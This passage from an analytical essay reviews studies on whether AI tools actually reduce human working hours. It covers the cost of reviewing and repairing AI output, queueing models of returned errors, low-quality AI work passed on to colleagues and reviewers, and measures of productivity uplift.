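In this calculation, review takes about 30 per cent of the expert's time with GPT-5 and 64 per cent with GPT-5.5. Even with a model that never failed, the routine could be at most 3.7 times as fast as working by hand, unless experts reviewed faster or stopped reviewing. They might well do either, as they would under Lijo's model.

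This evidence does not extend to the most recent models. According to EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, which ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first, scores models relative to one another, so its scores cannot replace the success rate in the formula.

### Correcting a machine translation

Translators have corrected machine output for decades, a job they call post-editing. Checking a translation is easier than checking a legal memo because the translator can compare it with the original sentence by sentence.

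In *Repairing Texts* (2001), the German linguist Hans Krings distinguished three kinds of effort in correcting machine translations. Temporal effort is the time a translator takes, technical effort is the typing and deleting, and cognitive effort is the thinking needed to spot an error and decide what to do about it. The three don't always rise together. A translator who stares at a sentence for a minute and changes one word has made little technical effort but a lot of cognitive effort.

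*Post-editing Effort of a Novel With Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (Toral, Wieling and Way, 2018) measured the time, keystrokes and pauses of six professional translators working on a chapter of the English fantasy novel *Warbreaker*. They translated some passages into Catalan from scratch and corrected machine translations of others. When they corrected the output of a neural system, then a new type of software, they produced 36 per cent more text in the same time than when they translated from scratch, which cut the time per passage by about a quarter. They also used 23 per cent fewer keystrokes. With an older, statistical system, they produced 18 per cent more text in the same time and used 9 per cent fewer keystrokes.

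The researchers treated pauses as a sign of thinking. Translators paused 42 per cent less often when they corrected the neural output, but their pauses were 25 per cent longer. This fits the idea that correcting replaces many small decisions about wording with fewer, harder ones about whether a sentence is right. Total time still fell. The study covers one chapter in one language pair, and today's systems translate far better than those of 2018.

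### Doctors, patients and clinical trials

A doctor answering a patient's message has to read the message and often the medical record, and an AI draft adds to that reading. In 2023, physicians at UC San Diego Health began to receive drafts generated by a language model inside the hospital's records system. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale et al., 2024) reports that physicians with drafts spent 21.8 per cent longer reading and sent replies that were 17.9 per cent longer. The time they took to reply did not change significantly.

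Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, studied 162 clinicians at Stanford. The clinicians used a draft for about 20 per cent of messages on average. The time they spent on replies did not change, but they reported feeling less burdened by work and less exhausted. Both studies tested language models from 2023, and neither randomly assigned the drafts, so other changes at the hospitals could have affected the results.

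AI note-taking has a better chance of saving time. These tools listen to a consultation and write the medical note, which the doctor can check against a fresh memory of the visit. Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 physicians at UCLA to one of two such tools or to their usual way of working. Those with Nabla spent 9.5 per cent less time on notes than the control group. Those with Microsoft's DAX spent 1.7 per cent less, which could be due to chance. The physicians used the tools in only about three visits out of ten, so the saving per recorded visit may have been larger. They also reported that the notes occasionally contained medically significant errors, such as omissions.

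Doctors may also take longer with AI but reason better. In a randomized trial that Lijo cites, physicians who could use GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case than those who could not, but their reasoning scored 6.5 per cent higher, so a hospital that measured only time would record a loss.

Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, studied clinical research coordinators, who organise clinical trials. Before a hospital can take part in a trial, coordinators have to copy details from the trial's protocol, such as who may take part, which visits patients must make and which side effects staff must report. The protocol sets out how the trial works and can run to more than 100 pages. Thirteen coordinators each worked on two protocols. In random order, they filled in an empty spreadsheet for one and reviewed,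 completed and corrected a spreadsheet that an AI system had filled in for the other.

The study reports a 40 per cent saving, based on median times of 150 minutes by hand and 90 with AI. The means were about 168 and 121 minutes, a saving of 28 per cent, which is the relevant figure for total hours of work. The coordinators reported their own times, and the researchers work for Banting Health AI, the company that built the system.

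Judging by the quality scores, the coordinators seem to have corrected rather little. The spreadsheet sections they completed averaged about 73 out of 100 with AI and 63 without it, since people working by hand often left difficult fields blank and sometimes miscopied a name or a number. But the AI system alone had scored 69.6 in a separate test on all 23 protocols. In three of the six categories of information, the reviewed spreadsheets scored slightly below the system's own average, and they scored clearly above it only on the rules for who may take part (94 against 78).

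The comparison is rough, because each coordinator saw different protocols and only 7 to 11 sections per category were reviewed. But it is consistent with the coordinators mostly accepting the draft. If they did, some of the hour they saved came from leaving in errors that neither they nor the system caught, although work done by hand contained even more errors. The scoring may also favour AI slightly, because the reference answers combined a human's answers with those of two AI models, and an AI model did the marking.

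The coordinators used a version of the system based on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. A later version, based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored 87.8. Nobody has timed coordinators using it. They would find fewer errors to repair, but would still need to search the protocol to check for them.

### People hired to repair AI output

Some clients realize only after generating a text or image that it needs repair, and then pay a freelancer to fix it. The BBC's *'I'm being paid to fix issues caused by AI'* (Bearne, 2025) describes Sarah Skidd, a marketing writer in Arizona, whom an agency hired to improve website text that a chatbot had written for a hospitality company. She found that small changes would not be enough and rewrote all of it, which took about 20 hours at $100 an hour. The chatbot's draft saved no writing time, and the client had also spent time producing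 it.

Repairing an AI-generated image can take longer than designing a new one. For NBC News' *Humans are being hired to make AI slop look less sloppy*, Yang (2025) interviewed Lisa Carstens, a designer in Spain whose clients bring her AI-generated logos with fuzzy lines and meaningless lettering. Some need only a touch-up. She has to redraw others from scratch while staying close to the AI version, because the client has grown attached to it, and this can take more time than designing a logo herself.

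Bearne reports that a British company used ChatGPT to change its website instead of asking Create Designs, the agency that looked after it. The change took the site down for about three days, and the repair cost £360.

These individual cases cannot show how often AI output needs this much repair, because journalists chose them for being striking and freelancers rarely see the drafts that clients could use unchanged. They also do not show whether the clients were worse off for trying AI first, because nobody recorded how long the clients spent on prompts. In the logo cases, even a rejected image may have helped by showing the designer what the client wanted.

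## Work passed on to other people

The clients who hired writers and designers to repair AI output paid for the extra hours, so the bills recorded them. Within a company or a volunteer project, a colleague, reviewer or editor usually fixes a poor draft, and nobody records those hours as time spent on using AI. The sender may have saved an hour, but someone else has spent an extra hour fixing the draft.

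AI makes it more common for people to pass work on to others, because they can send out more material and somebody has to read all of it. Readers can't tell at a glance which of it is poor, and senders have little reason to warn them. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer et al., 2026) cites research showing that admitting to AI use can make others trust a person less and think them less competent.

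### A queue in which errors come back

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that handles tasks such as insurance claims, legal files or code changes. Tasks arrive at random times and wait until the team is free. The model separates the time people spend working on a task from the time the task spends waiting, which is delay and not labour.

With AI, the first draft takes almost no human time. A person reviews it for *r* hours, and with probability *p* an error escapes and comes back as rework that takes *R* hours on average:

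average human time per task = *r* + *p* · *R*

AI saves labour only if this is less than the time the task takes by hand. Longer review lowers *p* along the same kind of curve as in Lijo's model of checking, but only to a floor:

*p* = *p*∞ + (*p*₀ − *p*∞) · e^(−*kr*)

Here *p*₀ is the chance of an error in an unreviewed draft, *p*∞ is the chance of an error that review would never find, and *k* is the rate at which the reviewer finds the other errors. Suppose *p*₀ is 30 per cent and *p*∞ is 4 per cent. A reviewer who reduces *p* to 5 per cent in half an hour would reduce it to just over 4 per cent in a full hour. If each escaped error takes six hours to fix, the extra half-hour of review saves less than four minutes of rework on average.

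For a team that can do one hour of work per hour, the average wait is

wait = *λ* · E[*T*²] / (2 · (1 − *λ* · E[*T*])),

where *λ* is the number of tasks that arrive per hour, E[*T*] is the average human time per task, and E[*T*²] is the average of its square. The square is there because a long job holds up other work in two ways. New tasks are more likely to arrive while it is under way, and they then have longer to wait until it ends.

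Suppose a task takes one hour on average by hand, with a standard deviation of half an hour. The squared coefficient of variation (the variance divided by the square of the mean) is then 0.25, and the average squared time is 1.25. With AI, every task takes half an hour of review, and 5 per cent of tasks come back and take another six hours. The mean time falls to 0.8 hours (0.5 + 0.05 × 6), but the average squared time rises to 2.35, because one task in twenty now takes six and a half hours.

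| | Human time per task | Wait at one task every two hours | Wait at 0.9 tasks an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1 hour | 0.63 hours | 5.6 hours |
| With AI, 5% come back | 0.8 hours | 0.98 hours | 3.8 hours |
| With AI, 10% come back | 1.1 hours | 2.5 hours | 200 hours |

When 0.5 tasks arrive an hour, AI cuts the team's labour by a fifth but lengthens the average wait by more than half. Most tasks go through quickly, but an occasional long repair holds up everything behind it. At 0.9 tasks an hour, a team working by hand is busy 90 per cent of the time and has a long queue. AI cuts the busy time to 72 per cent, which shortens the queue by more than the long repairs lengthen it. AI shortens the average wait only when more than about 0.81 tasks arrive an hour.

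If 10 per cent of tasks come back, AI increases both the wait and the labour, however busy the team is. In this example, AI stops saving labour once more than one task in twelve comes back.

AI can also let a team keep up with work it could not handle by hand. If 1.1 tasks arrive per hour and each takes an hour by hand, the queue grows without end. With the 5 per cent return rate, the team can keep up if it uses AI for more than about 45 per cent of its tasks. At 1.25 tasks an hour or more, the team could not keep up even if it used AI for everything.

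Bartolucci and Vivo also show how a long queue can lead to worse checking. Time spent on one draft delays all the tasks behind it, so the busier the team, the riskier a draft has to be before it is worth checking. In one of their calculations, as risky drafts become more common and the queue grows, the error risk at which a draft is worth checking rises from about 11 per cent to about 33 per cent. A reviewer who follows this rule lets through unchecked drafts with a 30 per cent chance of an error when such drafts are most common.

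Bartolucci and Vivo used illustrative numbers and did not test the model on a real team. The formula treats the review and the later rework as one uninterrupted job. If the rework came back as a separate task, the wait at one task every two hours would be roughly 0.85 hours instead of 0.98, which is still longer than when the work is done by hand.

A more important assumption is that errors return to the team that let them through. If customers or another department have to deal with them instead, the team records only half an hour per task, and AI seems to have halved the labour. In the example, total labour actually falls by a fifth, or rises by a tenth if twice as many errors escape.

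### Low-quality work sent to colleagues

Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, coined the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks polished but leaves the recipient to do the thinking. Their article uses a survey of full-time American employees by the Stanford Social Media Lab and BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"*, 40 per cent of respondents had received workslop in the past month. Recipients spent an average of 1 hour 51 minutes on each case, about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work properly.

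If these estimates are right, a memo that would have taken its author an hour and a half takes nearly two hours of a colleague's time, so total labour rises by 20 minutes plus whatever time the sender spent on the prompt. But the recipients were guessing from memory how long someone else's task would have taken. They were also describing cases they had already judged to be bad, so the figures leave out AI-assisted memos that caused no trouble.

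BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 a month per employee, and more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40 per cent of employees who received workslop. The average across the whole workforce is then about $75 a month per employee. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers calculated the cost from the time and salaries that respondents reported.

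BetterUp has a commercial interest in workslop, and its article ends by recommending its own coaching platform. Niederhoffer and Robichaux, the company's chief scientist and chief executive, wrote the follow-up, *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (2026), with Hancock. They report that people who feel competent and in control when using AI are half as likely to produce workslop, and they advise companies to build these "mindsets". The survey can't show that training would reduce workslop, since people who feel in control may have more time or easier jobs.

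Their other findings do less to help sell coaching. Just over half of the respondents admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful or poor. The main reason they gave was having too much to do. Forty-one per cent said their leaders had encouraged them to use AI without giving detailed instructions.

The survey has no figure for the years before generative AI. Employees were already writing bad memos and slide decks long before then, as Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) points out. Respondents would have spent some of the hours they blamed on AI reading bad work anyway.

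Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 1,534 Microsoft staff, and one part of the survey asked what people expect from a colleague who shares work made with AI. Of those who answered that part, 187 (18.9 per cent) said that AI moved work on to the reader. This finding goes against Microsoft's commercial interest, since the company sells AI tools and employs six of the nine researchers. The answers suggest that the problem is real and fairly common, but they don't show how many hours it takes up.

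One estimate is that American desk workers spend 3.4 hours a month, or about 2 per cent of a full-time month, dealing with workslop (low-quality AI-generated work). Many AI users report saving much more time than that, so workslop alone is unlikely to cancel out the savings, even if both figures are rough.

### Code review in software teams

Programmers usually submit new code as a pull request, which another programmer reviews before the code goes into a product. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* summarizes a 2025 analysis by Faros AI of more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21 per cent more tasks and merged 98 per cent more pull requests. Their pull requests were also 154 per cent larger, review time was 91 per cent longer, and there were 9 per cent more bugs. The standard measures of how fast and reliably whole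 organizations release software did not change.

Such data usually measure how long a change waits for approval, and much of that time is spent in a queue, so the 91 per cent may be mostly delay. Unless they read less carefully, reviewers almost certainly spent more hours too, because they had nearly twice as many changes to read and each one was larger.

DX's *The State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) covers more than 500 organizations, where AI generated 52 per cent of code in the second quarter of 2026, up from 34 per cent in the first. Developers who used AI saved an estimated four to six hours a week, but the median pull request had nearly doubled in size and reviews had become slower. Between the two quarters, developers' ratings of how easy their code was to understand rose by 3.8 per cent, while their confidence that a change would not break anything fell by 6.1 per cent. The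 share of time they spent on new features stayed flat.

Faros AI and DX both sell tools for measuring software teams, so they have a commercial interest in finding that AI's benefits are hard to see without careful measurement. DX also had no comparison group, because more than 90 per cent of developers now use AI. Other changes over the same months could explain part of the trend. Even so, the pattern agrees with Chen and Stratton's study of 718 firms, which found that code review was the obstacle after firms adopted agents.

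DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, collects data on how often teams release software and how often a release fails. In its 2024 report, each increase of 25 percentage points in AI adoption was associated with 1.5 per cent lower throughput and 7.2 per cent lower stability. In the 2025 report, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability.

The 2025 result is the best evidence that AI has sped up whole workflows, since throughput counts software that reaches users after review and testing. It doesn't show whether total labour fell, because failed releases create rework and DORA's figures don't include the hours spent on it. Both reports compare teams that chose how much AI to use, so better-run teams may have adopted more of it. DORA concludes that AI "amplifies what's already there".

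The reversal between 2024 and 2025 could reflect better tools or teams that had learned to handle the extra code. Another possible explanation, based on the queueing model, is that AI speeds delivery in teams that were already short of capacity and slows it in teams that had time to spare, but nobody has tested this. Makers of coding tools have noticed that work now piles up in code review. Cursor, whose editor METR's developers used in 2025, bought Graphite, which makes code review tools.

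### Maintainers of open-source projects

Reviewers in a company can complain to the author or the author's manager, but open-source maintainers, who are often unpaid, receive code and bug reports from strangers. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, analysed 1,154 posts from online developer discussions, most or all written in 2025. One developer described a team of six reviewers that received 30 pull requests a day. At half an hour per pull request, each reviewer would spend two and a half hours a day on reviews. Another developer felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code".

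In one case of rework, a designer built an entire web application with AI. The company hired a freelancer to clean up the code, and the freelancer deleted more than 90 of its 100 files.

These posts can't show how common such experiences are, because the researchers found them by searching for the phrase "AI slop" and excluded one discussion for being about using AI successfully. The posts do show how work passes to reviewers. When contributors submit code without reading it, they save time, and the reviewer becomes the first person to check it.

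The same study gives the example of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. The project paid rewards to people who reported security flaws, but ended the rewards after AI-generated reports took up the maintainers' time without turning up real flaws. The maintainers of the logging software Log4j and of the Godot game engine reported similar problems.

Maintainers have to sort through such reports much as film-makers sort through clips, but unlike film-makers, they can't stop the supply when too much of it is bad, because the reports come from strangers. Ignoring the reports is also risky, because a missed security flaw could do far more damage than the hours lost looking for it.

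Some teams have responded by giving part of the work back to the sender. Baltes and colleagues found developers who refuse to review more than 500 lines at a time, or who require authors to review their own code first or explain it in a live walkthrough. These rules also slow down people who write careful code, with or without AI.

### arXiv's limit on submissions

Scientists post research papers on arXiv, the largest archive of its kind, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check that each paper meets basic standards. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced that from 1 October 2026 nobody may submit more than two papers a month. Boboris called the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

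Submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or about 22 per 100 papers.

Nobody has published the moderators' hours, but if a paper takes three minutes to check, their load rose from about 1,000 to about 2,000 hours a month in those two years. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, other authors' papers can wait days or weeks. Moderators therefore do more work and everyone waits longer, which are the two problems in the queueing model.

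arXiv allows researchers to use AI if they disclose it, and some of the additional papers must be sound work that AI helped people finish sooner. Moderators still have to check these papers, and they have no quick way to tell them from what arXiv calls "thin papers of narrow scope". The rise had continued even though, in the previous twelve months, arXiv had stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, required new authors to be endorsed by an established one, and threatened a one-year ban for submitting AI slop.

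The preprint server's cap on submissions per person did not immediately stop submissions from rising. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4 per cent more than in September. One month is too short to judge the policy, and the cap affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers. It applies to whoever submits the paper, not to every co-author, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expected large collaborations to take turns submitting.

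Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap limits the science on record to what volunteers have time to handle. A scientist with AI tools and automated experiments may now go from a question to a result in days, but the cap holds back a third paper whether it is good or bad. Avasthi accepts that the load on moderators is a hard problem. Because rejected papers also count towards the limit of two, authors have a reason to check their work before submitting it, and the checking then falls to the people who know the papers best and chose to write them.

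## More output, higher standards and longer hours

Scientists who could write papers faster sent more of them to arXiv, and something similar can happen in any job. Even if AI halves the time each task takes, people may work longer days because customers order more, clients expect a better product, or workers take on tasks they would once have skipped.

### Coal, prices and demand

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had not reduced coal consumption. As *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) recounts, consumption rose because the better engines made coal more attractive and opened up new uses for it. This effect requires both improved efficiency and elastic demand, meaning that a fall in price raises the quantity sold by a larger proportion.

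The same reasoning works for hours of labour. Suppose the price of a product is proportional to the hours it takes, and customers buy a quantity proportional to *p*^(−*e*), where *p* is the price and *e* is the price elasticity of demand. If AI makes the work *s* times faster and the price follows, customers buy *s*^*e* times as much. Each unit takes 1/*s* of the hours, so

change in total hours = *s*^*e* × 1/*s* = *s*^(*e* − 1).

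The table shows what happens when the work becomes twice as fast.

| Elasticity of demand | Quantity sold | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as much | 29% fewer |
| 1 | 2 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as much | 41% more |
| 2 | 4 times as much | 100% more |

A faster tool reduces hours when the elasticity of demand is below 1 and adds hours when it is above 1. Improving the tool more moves hours further in the same direction, so better AI would not by itself bring hours back down where demand is elastic. The speedup *s* is for the whole job, not only the drafting.

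Prices rarely fall in proportion to labour costs, because customers also pay for materials, rent and profit. If labour makes up half the price, doubling the speed of work cuts the price by only a quarter. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers then buy 54 per cent more, and total hours fall by 23 per cent. If the price had halved, hours would have risen by 41 per cent. With the smaller price cut, hours would rise only if the elasticity were above about 2.4.

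Whether AI adds hours in this way depends on elasticities that nobody has measured for most AI-assisted work. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects estimates for a related market, the rental of computers over the internet. One study put the elasticity at 1.2 for Amazon's early service in 2013, while later ones found averages of 0.63 to 0.94 and a figure of about 0.5, so the estimates fall on both sides of 1 even within one market. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) applies the argument to software, where lower costs could lead people to pay for many programs that were not worth buying before, but it treats the size of that expansion as an open empirical question. Demand must also differ by product, since a company needs only one set of annual accounts however cheap accounting becomes but might want many more custom programs.

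### Three measures of uplift

An employee with a fixed eight-hour day can't respond to cheaper work by working more hours, but can spend the day differently. This makes it hard to say how much AI has helped, because the tasks before and after are no longer the same. In May 2026 METR distinguished three measures of uplift for this situation:

- **Uplift on old tasks** is how many times faster a person could now do the tasks they did before AI.
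- **Uplift on new tasks** is how many times longer the tasks they do now would take without AI.
- **Uplift in value** is how many times more valuable their work has become, allowing for the change of tasks.

Under some simplifying assumptions, uplift on old tasks is at most uplift in value, which is at most uplift on new tasks.

In METR's example, a software engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing pull requests, and each document or pull request takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but not for a document. The engineer still splits the day evenly, so daily output rises from four documents and four pull requests to four documents and eight pull requests. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33 per cent. The new day's work takes eight hours but would have taken 12 without AI, an uplift of 50 per cent.

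AI must raise the value of the engineer's day by between a third and a half. With AI, the engineer can finish the old day's work in six hours and spend the other two on more of the same mix. That produces a third more of everything, so the best use of the day must be worth at least a third more than the old day. Without AI, the engineer could have done two-thirds of the new day's work in eight hours. The old day was therefore worth at least two-thirds of the new one, so AI can have raised its value by at most half. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises by 41 per cent, which matches the figure in the table above only by coincidence.

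The gap between measures of uplift widens when AI speeds up some tasks far more than others. In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, while a document takes an hour either way. The engineer used to write four documents and less than one pull request a day, and now writes four of each. The uplift can be correctly measured as 67 per cent on the old tasks, 124 per cent in value or 200 per cent on the new tasks.

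The argument holds only if doing a third more of everything is worth a third more, which is false if nobody reads the extra documents. It also depends on people knowing how much AI speeds up each task and choosing their work accordingly, but the developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated the speedup.

Such a mistake can reverse the ranking. Suppose a pull request actually takes 75 minutes with AI instead of 60, but the engineer believes AI halves the time. The engineer cuts documents from four a day to two and increases pull requests to 4.8. By METR's measure, AI has made the old tasks 11 per cent slower and the new ones 15 per cent slower, but the value of the day has fallen by 23 per cent because the engineer has also picked the wrong mix. METR mentions other reasons why the ranking might fail, for instance that people spend time with AI now to learn skills that will be useful later.

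### Tasks that are worth doing only because they are cheap

Uplift on new tasks is most misleading for work that a person would never have done by hand. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) call such work "Cadillac tasks" in *Formal Uplift*, the mathematical companion to METR's note. One of the two researchers began building personal apps with Claude Code when Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could produce a working app in one attempt. With earlier tools, the apps had not been worth the effort. He had built practically none before, which they take as evidence that the apps were worth little compared with the effort they used to take.

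Their model includes the value people place on leisure, so it can also explain why someone would choose to work longer. Suppose an app would take 100 hours to build by hand, and its maker would give up at most five hours of free time for it. Without AI, the maker doesn't build it. If AI cuts the time to two hours, the maker builds it, works two hours more that week, and is better off by the equivalent of three hours of free time. Measured by uplift on new tasks, AI would have saved 98 hours, although the maker has saved none.

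Such tasks seem to be common among heavy users. In Anthropic's 2025 *Claude at Work Survey*, the company's engineers and researchers said that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. This figure is rough because the survey offered answers in bands of 20 percentage points and respondents were guessing what would have happened without AI. Examples of the extra work include dashboards that were nice to have and exploratory work not worth doing by hand. Respondents reported spending slightly less time on each kind of task but producing considerably more.

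Task substitution can also inflate estimates for a whole economy. METR thinks this probably happened in Tamkin and McCrory (2025), which used records of people using the Claude chatbot to estimate that it cut task time by 80 per cent. The paper applied this saving to the 11 per cent of American work in which people regularly used the chatbot, and calculated a productivity gain of roughly 17 per cent. But a person whose job includes writing memos may give the chatbot the ones that suit it, produce more of those than before, and still write the difficult ones by hand. The speedup on the memos in the chatbot's records then doesn't apply to the memos the person used to write.

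### Days with more than 24 hours of work

In 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a case of uplift on new tasks among 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models read each merged change and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to write it without AI. Epoch AI took the median estimate and spread the hours evenly over the days the contributor had worked on that change.

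In the second quarter of 2025, the contributors' work on 2 per cent of their working days (two days out of 101) would have taken at least 24 hours by hand. The share was about 1 per cent in the second half of 2025, then rose to 5.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and 8.2 per cent in the second. On three-quarters of the days in that last quarter, however, the work would have taken less than 12 hours by hand, which an engineer could manage in a long day.

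Epoch AI calls the result an upper bound on time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. If a contributor did in eight hours what would have taken 24 without AI, the uplift on new tasks was 3. METR's second example has the same uplift on new tasks, with an uplift of 2.2 in value and 1.7 on old tasks. The corresponding figures for Codex could be higher or lower, because they depend on what else the contributors would have done with the day.

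The analysis also doesn't include how long the contributors worked. Some of the days with the most output may have been 14-hour days, in which case part of the extra output came from longer hours. The estimates are also rough. For a typical change, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, so many days near the 24-hour line could belong on either side of it. But the models mostly agreed on which changes were bigger, so the upward trend is more reliable than the absolute numbers.

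### What happened inside companies

Data from inside a company can help distinguish higher output from longer hours. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and accounted for other trends in the company by using colleagues whose AI use had not changed as a comparison group.

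The company nearly reached its target, but only after ten months. Developers merged about 12 per cent more changes when they began using AI, and the gain grew with use to about 50 per cent. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, so developers may have worked up to about 10 per cent more days to produce 50 per cent more output. The added changes were also larger and included proportionally more new features and bug fixes, so developers had not simply cut their work into smaller pieces.

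The gain relied partly on reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, while automated reviewers took over much of the checking. The rate at which the company had to undo changes stayed flat. The company was keen on AI and gave its staff unlimited AI tools, so He and colleagues regard the gain as closer to an upper limit than to an industry average. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, which leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

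*AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026) reports that employees with access to AI tools at an American technology company worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more hours of the day, often without being asked. The company had about 200 employees and paid for AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the business school at the University of California, Berkeley, studied it from April to December 2025. One of them observed work on site two days a week, and they followed internal messages and interviewed more than 40 people.

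Product managers and designers began to write code, and researchers did engineering work. This made more work for the engineers, who had to review their colleagues' AI-written code, coach them and finish their half-complete pull requests. They often did this through informal messages that no one counted as code review. People sent prompts during lunch, in meetings or just before leaving their desks. They also ran several jobs at once, with agents working in the background while they wrote code by hand. One engineer had expected to work less but concluded that "you just work the same amount or even more."

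Ye said in an interview with Counts for the business school that the extra work feels voluntary and exciting at first. Colleagues and managers then get used to the higher output, so the extra effort becomes the normal standard, and people turn to AI even more to keep up. Employees said they felt momentum while prompting and experimenting, but some felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole.

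The study shows in detail how AI can lead people to do more, but not how many hours they added, because the researchers did not publish measured hours. They also had no similar company without AI for comparison, so growth or a demanding product launch could have lengthened the days too. Programmers elsewhere, including Willison (2026), recognize the description. In *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, he writes that he often works on two or three projects in parallel and finds his mental energy for the day almost gone after an hour or two, though this describes the strain he feels rather than the hours he works.

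### The data from monitoring software

ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees' computer use, has measured working time on a much larger scale. Its *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026) covers 163,638 employees at 1,111 companies from 2023 to 2025. For 10,584 of them, the company compared the 180 days before they started using AI with the 180 days after. Time spent on email rose by 104 per cent and on chat and messaging by 145 per cent, and time spent did not fall in any category of work. Burleigh (2026), in *AI promised supreme productivity, but it’s actually straining workloads for employees*, quotes the report's conclusion that "AI does not reduce workloads".

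The data do not support such a strong conclusion. ActivTrak's summary gives no comparison group for these increases, so we cannot tell how much time on email would have changed without AI. According to the press release *ActivTrak Study Finds AI Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (HRTech Cube, 2026), the smallest increase in any category was 27 per cent. If those categories made up a whole working day of 8 hours 53 minutes, the day would have grown to more than 11 hours. Yet the average workday across all employees shrank by nine minutes between 2023 and 2025. Many of the AI adopters may have started doing more of their work on monitored computers, for example because they were new to the company or had changed jobs within it.

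The press release does compare AI users with non-users on two other measures. AI users' daily focus time fell by 9 per cent while non-users' hardly changed, but AI users also had 9 per cent more days with a workload ActivTrak considers healthy. Saturday hours rose from 3 hours 10 minutes to 4 hours 37 minutes, though this must be an average over people who worked on a Saturday, and the summary doesn't give their number.

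The company's next analysis, *Moving Beyond the Hype* (Altemus, 2026), suggested the opposite. It followed 120,620 users until mid-2026 and found that AI users logged 17 more productive minutes a day than non-users. But the heaviest users, 2 per cent of the workforce, averaged a workday of 6 hours 46 minutes, 19 minutes shorter than moderate users' workday. Altemus presents this as a sign that deep use of AI saves time. The analysis compares different people in different jobs, however, so the gap could equally mean that people with shorter or more flexible days have jobs that suit heavy use.

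In a randomized experiment by Dillon and colleagues (2025), cited in *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), employees who received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, spent less time on email but did not change the number or mix of their tasks. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that AI always expands people's work, although the experiment tested an early assistant rather than agents. The effect may depend on the tool. A two-year study of code completion, described in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), found that developers shifted their time towards coding and away from project management.

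### Hours across whole countries

Denmark has better records of hours than most countries. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, such as accounting, law, teaching and software development. They linked the answers, from late 2024, to official records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They found no effect on pay or hours, and could rule out an average change of more than 2 per cent in either. The same was true of daily users.

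Among chatbot users, 85 per cent said they had moved the time they saved to other job tasks, and fewer than 10 per cent had taken more breaks or leisure. Roughly 17 per cent of users had entirely new tasks because of chatbots where employers promoted them, compared with about 8 per cent where employers did not. About 35 per cent of the new AI-related tasks consisted of checking AI output for quality or compliance. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, one in ten reported extra work, mostly from monitoring and responding to students' use of AI.

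An employee who fills the saved time with other tasks and goes home at the usual hour works the same total hours, as if the elasticity of demand were exactly 1. But the Danish records contain hours as employers report them, so they probably miss prompts sent from home in the evening.

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, used diaries from the American Time Use Survey, in which people describe the previous day in 15-minute steps. They measured each occupation's exposure to AI by having a GPT model compare its tasks with AI patents. After ChatGPT's release, weekly working hours in occupations at the 75th percentile of exposure increased by about 3.75 hours relative to those at the 25th percentile.

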